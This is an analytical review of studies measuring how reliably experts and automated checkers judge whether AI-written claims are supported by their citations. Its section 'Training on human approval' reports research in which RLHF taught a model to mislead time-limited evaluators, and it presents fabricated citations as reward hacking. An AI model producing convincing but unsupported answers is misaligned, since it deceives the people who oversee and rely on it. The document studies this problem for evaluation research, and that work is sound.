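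The right-hand column is low partly because it covers only statements that at least one clinician rejected, which includes every lone objection and excludes all unanimous approvals. When one of the three clinicians disagrees with the other two, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement on that statement is 33%. If the published percentages are averages over pairs, 34.0% is close to what we would see if almost every "Not Supported" verdict met with disagreement. Unanimous rejections must then have been rare, unless all three clinicians often chose different labels.

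Agreement corrected for chance shows the same pattern. Chung and colleagues measured it with Gwet's AC1, which resembles kappa but is less affected when most items get the same label. AC1 was 0.88 for all short claims from the model's summaries, but 0.09 for those that at least one clinician had marked "Not Supported".

This matters because people check citations to find the bad ones. At least one clinician chose "Not Supported" for 3,402 statements, about a quarter of the total, and a single vote must have decided the reference label for many of these. A checker can match labels like these on more than 90% of statements mainly by recognising claims that nobody disputes.

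The table also shows that agreement depends on how much text reviewers rate at once. Clinicians agreed more often on short claims than on whole sentences, but they may not have judged the text more consistently. If a sentence contains four claims and two reviewers disagree about one of them, they disagree about the sentence but agree on three of the four claims.

Agreement was lower on the doctors' own summaries. The doctors could draw on conversations with the patient and notes from other departments, which the records in the study lacked. Many sentences in these summaries were also fragments, instructions or questions, and almost 20% stated nothing that could be true or false.

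### Choosing a report and checking its citations

Researchers who compare deep research systems often ask experts which of two reports they prefer. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI examined how well this works in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They recruited five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to compare answers to computer science questions. For each of 200 questions, two experts read the same three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. This gave 600 pairwise comparisons, each made by two experts.

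The experts agreed on 55.0% of the comparisons. This is a strict figure, because it counts a tie from one expert and a slight preference from the other as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half a point. That can't be the whole calculation, since half a point for every disagreement would raise the figure only to 77.5%. Still, some of the disagreements were clearly mild.

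Agreement also depended on which systems the experts compared. It was 73.1% for a strong system against a weak one and 55.3% for the two best systems. Similar benchmarks report agreement of 68% to 84%, but they often compare fewer systems, so their experts may have had easier choices.

A preference combines many judgements, so two people could agree about every citation and still prefer different reports. One expert's medals followed mostly the reports' relevance and coverage, while another's followed relevance and how fully the citations supported the claims. The LLM judge's scores for citation recall, the share of claims fully supported by citations, matched the experts' choice of winner in only 41.9% of comparisons.

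Hwang and colleagues therefore also asked experts about citations directly. At first the experts chose five to eight central claims from each report, but the judge had often not assessed those claims. In a follow-up, 15 researchers in AI and language processing received 80 claims that the judge had labelled, together with excerpts from the cited sources. They had to mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources supported every part of it.

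The judge and the researchers agreed in 69% of cases on whether the claim had full support, and in 75% on whether an individual citation supported it. When they disagreed about full support, the judge was more lenient in 85% of cases. Of the 80 claims, the judge passed about 21 that a researcher rejected and rejected about four that a researcher passed. An audit that relied on this judge would probably overstate how well the reports supported their claims.

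Some of the disagreement came from unclear writing. Researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing, and excluding those claims raised agreement to 75% on full support and 81% on individual citations. Hwang and colleagues don't report how often two researchers agreed on the same claim in this follow-up, so we can't say whether another researcher would have done better than 69%.

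This figure is well below SourceCheckup's 88%, but the tasks were different. SourceCheckup's doctors compared one short medical statement with one source, while the researchers had to decide whether several excerpts together supported every part of a scientific claim.

### How much depth of expertise matters

Hwang and colleagues tested whether how well experts know a topic affects their agreement with an LLM judge. In the near-expert condition, four experts each picked five existing questions in or close to their field. In the deep-expert condition, five experts each wrote five questions about a topic they knew intimately, usually from their own research. In both conditions, the experts rated the reports on each quality separately. The table shows how often the expert and the judge agreed on which of two reports was better, or that they were tied.

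| Quality | Near-experts (60 comparisons) | Deep experts (75 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four below | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Coverage of the question | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. They suggest that people who know the literature well have more specific expectations about how much evidence a claim needs. All five rank correlations between experts and the judge were lower for the deep experts, which is consistent with the conclusion.

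The evidence for this is thin. On citation recall, the judge agreed with near-experts in 38 of 60 comparisons and with deep experts in 40 of 75. That gap could easily be due to chance, especially as several comparisons came from the same question and the same person. On relevance, the judge agreed more often with deep experts. The two conditions also used different questions, and the second replaced Elicit with another system. Each deep expert worked alone on their own questions, so we don't know whether two deep experts would have agreed with each other.

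In another follow-up, the experts reconsidered 151 passages where they and the judge had disagreed about relevance. They could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own verdict only about 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more inclined to switch, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective. Experts evidently would not always defend their first label, although the judge's explanation, which they often saw, may have persuaded some of them too easily.

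Deeper knowledge can make a reviewer more lenient, as with the calcium carbonate claim in *ExpertQA*, or stricter. A chemist might reject a claim because of a condition that a general reader would overlook.

### A blind second reader for legal answers

Checking a citation to a court decision involves more than finding matching words. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study, tested three commercial legal research tools and GPT-4 on 202 legal questions. Three legally trained labellers graded the responses, one labeller per response. A fourth then graded a random sample of 48 responses without seeing the earlier labels or discussing the task with the others. This person had only the written criteria, so the exercise tested whether they were clear enough for someone else to apply.

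Each response was finally labelled accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The fourth labeller agreed with the original label on 41 of the 48 sampled responses (85.4%), with a kappa of 0.77.

This kappa is far above the 0.33 in the earlier invented example, although the percentage agreement is similar, because the responses were spread more evenly over the labels. The two published figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on only about 37% of the responses. The sample was small, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 73% and 93%.

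The label also combines several judgements. Two lawyers could both mark a response as hallucinated, one because it misstated the law and the other because the cited case did not support the claim. This would count as agreement, so a kappa for the final label doesn't measure how consistently lawyers judge whether a citation supports a claim.

### Why accuracy scores are not comparable

In many studies, experts score the accuracy of answers without looking at any source. For *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026), three physicians specialising in a group of rare lymphatic diseases scored 175 answers about those diseases from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). They did not know which of seven models had written each answer. The intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.852.

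The number happens to have the same digits as the 85.2% agreement between SourceCheckup's doctors, but it means something else. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between the raters and random noise. In the version that Zhao and colleagues used:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

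If the variance between answers is 1.50 and the other two terms add up to 0.26, the result is 1.50 / 1.76, or 0.85. Suppose the same physicians then rate a batch of answers that are all fairly good, so the variance between answers falls to 0.25. The result drops to 0.25 / 0.51, or 0.49, even though the physicians are as consistent as before.

The rare-disease answers varied widely in quality, with GPT-4's averaging 4.77 and the weakest model's 2.64. Some of the models were small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. Specialists can easily tell a poor answer from a good one, but three of them might agree much less when ranking answers from several of today's best models.

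How near misses count also depends on the scoring method. A 4 from one physician and a 5 from another count as a small difference in an intraclass correlation. With support labels, "full" and "partial" are two different answers. For a separate analysis, Zhao and colleagues grouped scores of 1 to 3 as low and 4 to 5 as high, so a 3 and a 4 became opposite verdicts.

Most importantly, the physicians judged whether the answers were true, not whether any source supported them. A high correlation on accuracy is therefore no evidence that physicians would agree on whether a source supports an answer.

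Questions about the sources themselves also vary in difficulty. In *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, experts rated how reliable the cited sources were and reached a kappa of 0.842 on ChatGPT's 45 references and 0.935 on DeepSeek's 268. Recognising a national health agency or a peer-reviewed journal is usually easier than deciding whether a particular page supports a sentence. In *Fabricated citations*, where software had already flagged every reference they saw, three reviewers reached only 0.71 on the seemingly even easier question of whether a reference exists.

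### Where reviewers split

Reviewers may disagree when the source supports only part of a claim. One model-written summary in Chung and colleagues' data describes a patient who "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". According to the nursing notes, staff put him on a breathing tube for a procedure. The summary is right that he was intubated and seriously ill, but the notes give a different reason for the tube. VeriFact rejected the claim, but a clinician who cared mainly about what had happened to the patient might accept it. None of the three labels let reviewers record that only the cause was wrong.

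Reviewers also need to know how much they may infer. VeriFact labelled another claim from the same summary, that the patient had a history of cardiomyopathy, "Not Supported" because the notes it had retrieved never mentioned the condition, although they described extensive heart problems. It labelled the claim that he had arrived vomiting "Not Addressed" for much the same reason, since the notes didn't mention that either. Human reviewers may also differ in how they choose between these labels. When at least one clinician chose "Not Addressed" for a short claim from a model's summary, agreement was only 31.1%. Merging the two labels would remove some of this disagreement, but the results would no longer distinguish claims the record contradicts from claims it doesn't mention.

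Clinicians may also disagree about whether a patient's medication is enough to establish a diagnosis that doesn't appear in the notes, and more medical training would not resolve the disagreement.

In other cases, a reviewer needs field knowledge to see a problem at all. One answer that Wu and colleagues examined recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, a device that sends current through the heart in one direction. According to Stanford HAI, the source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. A reviewer who doesn't know the difference could easily dismiss the absence of "monophasic" from the source as a detail.

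Legal citations often raise this problem. *Hallucination-Free?* describes an answer from Lexis+ AI that presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as good law. The answer cited a decision that discusses the rule but overrules it. In another example, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game *Second Life*. The words are in the opinion, but the court was describing an announcement by the company being sued.

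Reviewers need such knowledge to apply the study's definition of "grounded". A response has to rest on law that governs the question, so a real case from the wrong jurisdiction fails even if the tool summarises it perfectly. The same citation would pass the "According to" test described earlier. Two competent lawyers could therefore disagree because they were applying different definitions, even if both read the case correctly.

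### Agreement when everyone is wrong

Better instructions can make reviewers more consistent, but they don't guarantee that the reviewers are right. In *Doo v. Packwood*, an appeal court reversed a trial court's finding that a restriction on opening a grocery store was unenforceable. Westlaw's tool gave the trial court's view as the result of the case. If three lawyers checked that answer by searching the opinion for "unenforceable", and all stopped at the paragraph describing the trial court's finding, they would all agree that the case supports the claim. A majority vote would then make their mistake the reference standard.

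A few shared mistakes can greatly change the accuracy estimated from agreement. If all three doctors in SourceCheckup had misjudged the same 5% of pairs (about 14 of the 284) and made their other mistakes independently, they could still have agreed on 85.2% of all pairs. But each doctor would have been right only 87% of the time rather than 92%, and the majority 93% rather than 98%.

The checker's accuracy then depends on whether it made the same mistakes as the doctors. If it correctly labeled all the pairs that misled them, it could match the majority on 88.0% of pairs and be about 95% accurate, clearly better than any of the doctors. If it got all those pairs wrong too, the same 88.0% would mean that it was about 85% accurate, slightly worse than the doctors. Adding more doctors who make the same mistakes would not help tell these cases apart. Researchers would need claims whose correct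 label they know before anyone reviews them.

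## Planted-error experiments: how many faults experts find

A planted error is a fault that researchers insert on purpose. Because they know the right verdict in advance, they can count even the errors that every reviewer missed.

The batch must also contain sound claims, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Measuring a reviewer's performance therefore requires two figures, the catch rate (the share of faulty claims rejected) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound claims rejected).

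Planting an error is also easier than proving that an existing claim is wrong, which can mean reading much of the literature. Researchers who alter a claim just have to confirm that the change made it false. But these experiments only measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors researchers thought to plant, and models may make other kinds.

### The DeepFact experiment

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) planted errors in deep research reports. They recruited doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student wrote six research questions in areas where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. Three deep research systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, wrote the reports. Each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each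 system. The final test set has 15 reports, which implies that only five students took part.

A single report can contain hundreds of claims, so the team sampled about 40 from each. They favoured claims that were central to the report or that an automated checker had marked as doubtful. The students labelled each one "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory". They judged it against the published literature as a whole, so the task was broader than a grounding check.

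About a quarter of the items were hidden test claims. Most were real sentences from the reports that the team had altered to introduce one of three kinds of error:

- Collection errors concern where a fact came from. In a report on antibiotic resistance in soil, the team swapped two citations, so that each paper received credit for the other's finding.
- Analysis errors misstate the evidence. The same topic supplied a sentence about resistance genes, which the team changed from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in every 300.
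- Generalization errors stretch a finding too far. A study of 245 Duolingo learners had found that perseverance was among the factors associated with better listening scores. The altered sentence called it the primary factor and gave motivation and age little influence.

The remaining test claims were sound. The team picked sentences that had an explicit citation and stated something narrow, such as a single statistic. A language model checked that the citation supported each sentence, and a person then confirmed it.

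The students knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to be paid in full, but they gave the right verdict on only 60.8% of the test claims. Huang and colleagues report that the students' confidence was high but publish no figures for it, so we can't tell whether the wrong verdicts were concentrated among the claims that students had marked "uncertain".

### What 60.8% means

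Of the 143 test claims, 120 were faulty and 23 were sound. An accuracy of 60.8% means 87 verdicts were correct. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of those were on faulty claims, but we can work out the minimum and maximum.

If the students were right about all 23 sound claims, they caught 87 − 23 = 64 of the faulty ones:

64 / 120 = 53%

If they were wrong about all 23 sound claims, all 87 right verdicts were catches:

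87 / 120 = 73%

The true catch rate is probably near the lower end, because the team chose sound claims that were easy to verify. If the students approved 20 of the 23 sound claims, for example, they caught 67 of the 120 planted errors, or 56%.

A reviewer who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 120/143, or 84%. The students' checking could still be more useful, because such a reviewer can't tell a sound claim from a faulty one. But the 60.8% depends heavily on the unusual mix of claims, so it doesn't show how often experts are right about an ordinary report.

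A batch of 100 claims, 27 of them unsupported, shows the difference. That is roughly the unsupported share among the claims the study left unaltered, although doubtful claims were overrepresented in that sample. A reviewer who catches 56% of the faults and approves 20 of every 23 sound claims would judge about 79 of the 100 claims correctly. She would miss 12 of the 27 faults, and about one in six of the claims she approved would be unsupported.

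The estimate is also imprecise. Treating the 143 verdicts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 69% for the accuracy. Only five students checked the test claims, roughly 29 each, so one unusually careless student could have lowered the overall accuracy by several points.

### Letting an agent dispute the verdict

In each of the study's next three rounds, an AI agent checked the same claims and gave a verdict with reasons. Where it disagreed with the student, the student weighed the agent's reasons against the existing ones and decided whether to change the label. The students did not know how good the agents were. The team told them only that the agents made mistakes and that some of the students' own earlier labels were wrong.

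The first agent used SmolAgents, an open-source framework, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The second and third were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 respectively. The table's last column gives the lowest and highest catch rates compatible with the number of correct verdicts.

| Round | Accuracy | Right verdicts out of 143 | Possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
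| Students alone | 60.8% | 87 | 53% to 73% |
| After SmolAgents | 80.4% | 115 | 77% to 96% |
| After DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 122 | 83% to 100% |
| After DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 130 | 89% to 100% |

The students must have caught more of the planted errors after the first agent than they did alone, because even their lowest possible catch rate after it is above their highest possible rate alone. How they judged the sound claims is less clear. By the last round, they could have approved all 23 or as few as 10.

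Huang and colleagues also counted how often the student and the agent corrected or misled each other. The totals in their breakdown match those of the first round with an agent, and the counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Student at first | Agent | Student afterwards | Share of test claims | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 44.8% | 64 |
| wrong | right | right | 22.4% | 32 |
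| right | wrong | right | 13.3% | 19 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 11.2% | 16 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2.8% | 4 |

The agent alone was right about 104 claims (73%), which was better than the students alone. The students and the agent together did better than either alone. On 63 claims, one was right and the other wrong. The students settled 51 of these correctly (81%), whereas someone who always sided with the agent would have been right about 40 (63%).

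The agent could mislead students only when they had been right and it was wrong, which happened 23 times. Students gave up the right verdict in four of those cases, or 17%. The 2.8% figure for misled students is lower because it is a share of all the test claims.

None of the 16 mistakes that the student and the agent shared was found in this round, presumably because students only had to work on disputed claims. The later agents must have helped correct at least three of the 16, since only 13 wrong verdicts remained at the end.

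Huang and colleagues also calculated what the final accuracy would have been if the students had settled only some of the disputes in each round, chosen at random. It would have been 76.2% with a quarter of the disputes settled and 89.5% with three quarters, almost as high as with all of them.

### Did the agents make the difference?

In the version published in July 2026, Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are "better auditors than one-shot labelers". The main weakness of this conclusion is that no group of students re-checked the claims without an agent. By the second round, the students knew the reports and the relevant papers better, and might have corrected some of their mistakes just by looking again. Students also learn from an agent's objection which claims deserve more time, which could help even if the agent's reasons were worthless. A second group of students could have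 spent the same amount of extra time re-checking claims picked at random.

The students changed 32 of the 40 wrong verdicts that the agent correctly disputed (80%), but only four of the 23 right ones that it wrongly disputed (17%). This is some indirect evidence that they could tell most good objections from bad ones, because if the objections had simply unsettled them, they would have abandoned right and wrong verdicts about equally often. It is unknown how much of their ability to do so came from the agent's evidence and how much from their own second look.

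Planted errors may also differ from those a model makes unprompted. Huang and colleagues say they based theirs on faults they had seen in real reports during a pilot study. Some of the unplanted errors the students found do look similar. According to one report, a trial called PILLAR found in 2024 that 75% of US participants preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to a daily pill. The trial was still running, and the cited press release did not mention it.

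But altering a sentence can leave traces. In two of the three published examples of planted errors, the altered version lacks the original's link to its source. If the students saw these sentences as printed, the missing link could have made them suspicious or made the claim harder to check. The study can't show whether natural errors are easier or harder to catch than planted ones, because the reference labels for the unaltered claims came from the same students' verdicts.

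Some of the test claims might also have been labelled incorrectly. About a month after the last round, the team showed the students each test claim and how it had been made. The students agreed with the intended verdict 99.3% of the time, which corresponds to 142 of the 143 claims. This is some evidence that the labels were right, since the students had initially got 56 of the claims wrong and might have been tempted to blame the test. But it is hard to deny that an altered sentence is wrong after seeing it beside the original. An independent expert who had seen neither might have raised more objections.

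The team also had an interest in the result, since it had built the checker for the last two rounds. This is less of a concern because 28 of the 43 right verdicts gained over the three rounds came in the first, when the agent ran on someone else's framework. Huang and colleagues resampled the reports at random and estimated a gain of 4.9 points from the second agent to the third, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the 15 reports as independent although each student apparently checked three of them.

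### Narrow expertise and fatigue

Before recruiting the students, Huang and colleagues themselves tried checking reports about language models. They found that even a small mismatch between an annotator's expertise and a report's topic made checking slower and less reliable. An annotator who specialised in training language models by reinforcement learning struggled with a report on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents it has looked up. Someone who had worked on retrieval but since moved to another topic could be unfamiliar with the latest papers.

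Using more senior reviewers did not solve the problem, because faculty members in these trials often had broader knowledge but noticed fewer of the fine details. The team therefore required current doctoral students for the main experiment. Studies should describe their reviewers' expertise more specifically than "a computer scientist" if the relevant competence covers only one part of language model research.

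Adding a second annotator helped less than the team had expected. When a report was slightly outside the second annotator's field, that annotator tended to defer to the first or reach the same superficial judgement. This raises agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Annotators also tired as they worked through a long report, concentrating well on the first few claims but performing worse on later ones. A single difficult claim could take hours because the evidence was scattered over several technical papers. To limit the strain in the main experiment, the team had the students check only a sample of claims and built an interface that let them stop and resume.

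These are observations from the pilot, without published error rates, so we don't know how steep the decline was. A later study could measure it by planting errors at different points in the batch and comparing the catch rates. The pilot observations suggest that a reviewer's verdicts on claims late in a long report deserve less trust than those on earlier claims.

### Planted errors in journal peer review

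Researchers planted errors in scientific papers long before language models wrote reports. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes the best-known experiment, published in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*. A journal invited 607 reviewers to assess three reports of randomised trials. The researchers had removed the original authors' names and added nine major errors.

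According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 *BMJ* reviewers checked each altered paper, which contained nine major errors and five minor ones. On average they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the major errors, or 29% to 33%. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none.

The number of errors found also varied between reviewers. For the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors. It would have been only about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of spotting each error, independently of the others. Some reviewers were evidently much more thorough or skilled than others, so when an editor sends a paper to only one, the number of errors found depends considerably on who that reviewer is.

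The catch rate is much lower than in *DeepFact*, but the tasks were very different. Peer reviewers receive a whole paper and have to decide where to look, whereas the doctoral students had to give a verdict on each sampled sentence. Peer reviewers may also notice an error without mentioning it, or stop looking once they have found enough to recommend rejection. The 29% to 33% therefore probably understates what the same people could find if asked whether each claim was right. A physician or lawyer who reads through an AI-written report before using it is in much the same position as a peer reviewer.

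The faults were different too. Reviewers of trial reports look for problems such as inadequate randomisation, and may never open the references. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a similar design, with ten errors deliberately added to each of five papers from the journal *Neurology*. Those errors concerned statistics and research methods, and many broke published guidelines for reporting studies. The experiments provide a useful baseline for how much trained readers overlook, but they don't measure how well anyone checks citations.

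Planted-error experiments are rare even in research on peer review. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* examined 22 randomised trials, of which only two used manuscripts with planted errors. The other 20 used ordinary submissions, for which nobody had a complete list of errors.

### When the reviewer sees the AI's answer first

In *DeepFact*, the students gave their own verdicts before they saw an agent's. Many professionals instead see the software's answer first, then approve or correct it. They may then show automation bias, a tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it.

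*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

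| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did best, but even they rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. In *DeepFact*, students kept 19 of the 23 correct verdicts that an agent wrongly disputed. One likely reason is that the students had already committed to a verdict. They had also been warned that the agents made mistakes, and could read the agents' reasons and look for evidence against them. The radiologists had only the image and a suggested category, and they had already seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

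Neither experiment varied the order of the steps, so we can't say how much each of these differences mattered. Someone could test this by giving two groups the same claims and faulty verdicts, and having only one group write down its own verdict first. Until then, it seems prudent to have reviewers label a claim before they see the software's verdict. This takes more time, but it records what the reviewer would have decided alone.

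Professional review can work well under other conditions. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence odd, and a clinician who was present can remember what the patient said. Reviewers of a deep research report seldom have either advantage, because a false claim can read naturally and they may never have seen the source. Omissions from clinical notes are harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

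Nobody planted the errors in those speech-recognition notes, so the figures include only errors that someone eventually found. They could look better than the figures from a planted-error experiment on the same notes.

### Training on human approval

A 2024 experiment illustrates another limitation of planted errors. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, the model can learn to give more of them.

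Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens unintentionally under ordinary training. They gave people a limited time, for example three to ten minutes, to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems, then compared the verdicts with the known answers.

After the training, the model was better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. Its errors were harder to see, so the evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they approved, rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

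A researcher who plants an error usually makes one change to a sentence. The model in this experiment was rewarded for convincing answers over many rounds of training, so its mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones. If so, planted-error experiments overstate how many of a model's own errors experts would catch. The comparison is limited because the evaluators were short of time and the tasks did not involve checking citations. An expert with a day to read the sources might do much better.

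*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that invented citations fit the definition of reward hacking, which is scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal is an answer with real sources, and the stand-in is an answer that looks sourced. The people who compare answers during training can tell the two apart only by opening the references, and they usually don't because it takes too long.

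This may be hard to solve by looking inside the model. Wen and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise answers from a model designed to mislead people. The probe did not work on the model that had learned to mislead people unintentionally. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cautions that such a failure doesn't prove that the model has no internal signal of fabrication, since the probe may have learned to recognise a different signal.

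## Experts and automated checkers judging the same claims

When a reviewer and a checker label a claim differently, the agreement rate doesn't show which of them made the mistake. To find out, someone has to recheck the disputed claims against the evidence. Two research teams have done this, one with short web passages and the other with scientific and general claims.

### Trained assessors and GPT-4o

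The web passages come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared 10,907 support labels from human assessors with GPT-4o's labels for the same items. NIST trained the assessors for the task, but they were not domain experts.

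Each item paired one sentence from an answer with the first passage it cited. The answers came from 45 submissions by research groups and covered 36 questions from Bing's search logs. A typical passage had 500 to 1,000 characters. If a sentence cited three passages that supported it only in combination, the right label for the first was still "partial". This lowers the scores but affects the assessors and GPT-4o equally.

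For 22 of the questions, the assessors labelled 6,742 pairs without seeing GPT-4o's verdict. The table shows how the two sets of labels overlap, as a share of all pairs. Some cells are calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: full** | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| **Assessor: partial** | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
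| **Assessor: none** | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| **Total** | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

The assessor and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of pairs, for a kappa of about 0.33. In 70% of the disagreements, GPT-4o's label indicated more support than the assessor's. The most common disagreement was over pairs that the assessor labeled as no support and GPT-4o labeled as partial support.

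The gap between GPT-4o's and the assessors' pass rates depends on whether partial support counts as a pass. If only full support counts, GPT-4o passed 46% of the pairs and the assessors passed 41%. If partial support also counts, GPT-4o passed 82% and the assessors passed 65%.

GPT-4o was much better at ranking the competing systems. Thakur and colleagues gave full support one point and partial support half a point, then compared GPT-4o's rankings with the assessors' using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The values were all above 0.79, so roughly nine in ten pairs of systems were in the same order. Many errors on single citations average out over hundreds of sentences. This helps a developer compare how well systems cite, but not a physician checking one particular citation.

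### When assessors saw GPT-4o's label first

For the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before they gave their own. The labels matched on 72% of 4,165 pairs, and kappa rose to about 0.57. Automation bias may explain much of the increase, but these questions may also have been easier.

The labels GPT-4o gave would explain little of the higher agreement in the second set. It gave the label "partial", which the assessors disputed most often, to 36% of the pairs in the first set and 32% in the second. If the assessors had accepted each label as often as they did in the first set, this difference would have raised agreement only from 56% to 57%. The second set could still have been easier in other ways, such as having clearer passages.

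The sharpest conflicts, where GPT-4o labeled a pair fully supported and the assessor labeled it unsupported, did not become rarer: they made up 5.9% of pairs in the first set and 6.3% in the second. The largest drop, from 15.1% to about 8.5%, was in pairs that GPT-4o labeled partially supported and the assessor labeled unsupported. An assessor who sees the label "partial" might look again and find a supporting phrase she had missed, or she might decide that the difference is too small to object to. Agreement would rise either way, but the labels would improve only if she looked again. To find out which happened, researchers would need to use the same pairs in both conditions and establish the correct labels independently.

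### Who was right about the disputed pairs

Thakur and colleagues then drew about 15 disagreements at random from each question, 537 in total, and had another person judge them from scratch.

| | Matched the assessor | Matched GPT-4o | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors had worked unaided | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| Assessors had seen GPT-4o's label | 37% | 52% | 11% |

For the pairs that assessors had labeled unaided, the new judge's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessors. For the other pairs, it was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the assessors. All four values are low partly because the sample included only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed, so the judge could never match both. Someone choosing among the three labels at random would match each side a third of the time, about as often as the judge matched the unaided assessors.

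Disputes made up 44% of the unaided pairs. If the sampled disputes are representative, GPT-4o's lead of 20 percentage points on disputes amounts to about nine points over all the pairs. Thakur and colleagues suggest that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges for this task.

This conclusion rests on one person's labels, which may also be wrong. The new judge labeled half of the disputed sentences fully supported, while the original assessors had labeled 47% of them unsupported and GPT-4o had labeled about half partially supported. A lenient third reader will tend to agree with the more lenient of two earlier ones, regardless of which is right. If the new judge was right, GPT-4o was often too strict, and the original assessors were even stricter.

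Adding a second model as a tie-breaker didn't help much. On the unaided pairs, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B agreed far more with GPT-4o (kappa of 0.60) than with the assessors (−0.20). But like GPT-4o, it labeled about half of the disputed sentences partially supported, while the human judge more often chose "full". Two models may agree because both tend to choose the middle label.

The assessors sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, one answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gives both ages, but the assessor marked the sentence as unsupported, while GPT-4o correctly marked it as fully supported.

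Assessors also passed sentences that the cited passage didn't support. One accepted a claim that Swift started dating Harry Styles soon after she broke up with Conor Kennedy. Thakur and colleagues suspect that the assessors sometimes relied on their own knowledge of the topic. The expert who accepted the calcium carbonate claim in *ExpertQA* may have done the same.

GPT-4o made other kinds of mistakes. It confused similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, so it rated a claim as fully supported when the claim's last detail was missing from the passage. It also rated sentences as partially supported when they shared only a theme with the passage. This last mistake would produce the most common kind of disagreement in the table.

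Some of the supposed mistakes are debatable. One sentence said that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety. The assessor labelled it fully supported, while GPT-4o labelled it partially supported. Thakur and colleagues side with the assessor, but the excerpt they print describes only one such partner, John Mayer, so a strict reader could defend GPT-4o's label.

### The 2025 round

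The next year's evaluation used longer questions and a different judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that NIST's assessors and the model both scored the systems' citations on 17 questions. The model gave almost every system a higher score than the assessors did. The assessors gave the best system 0.84, and the model gave it 0.95.

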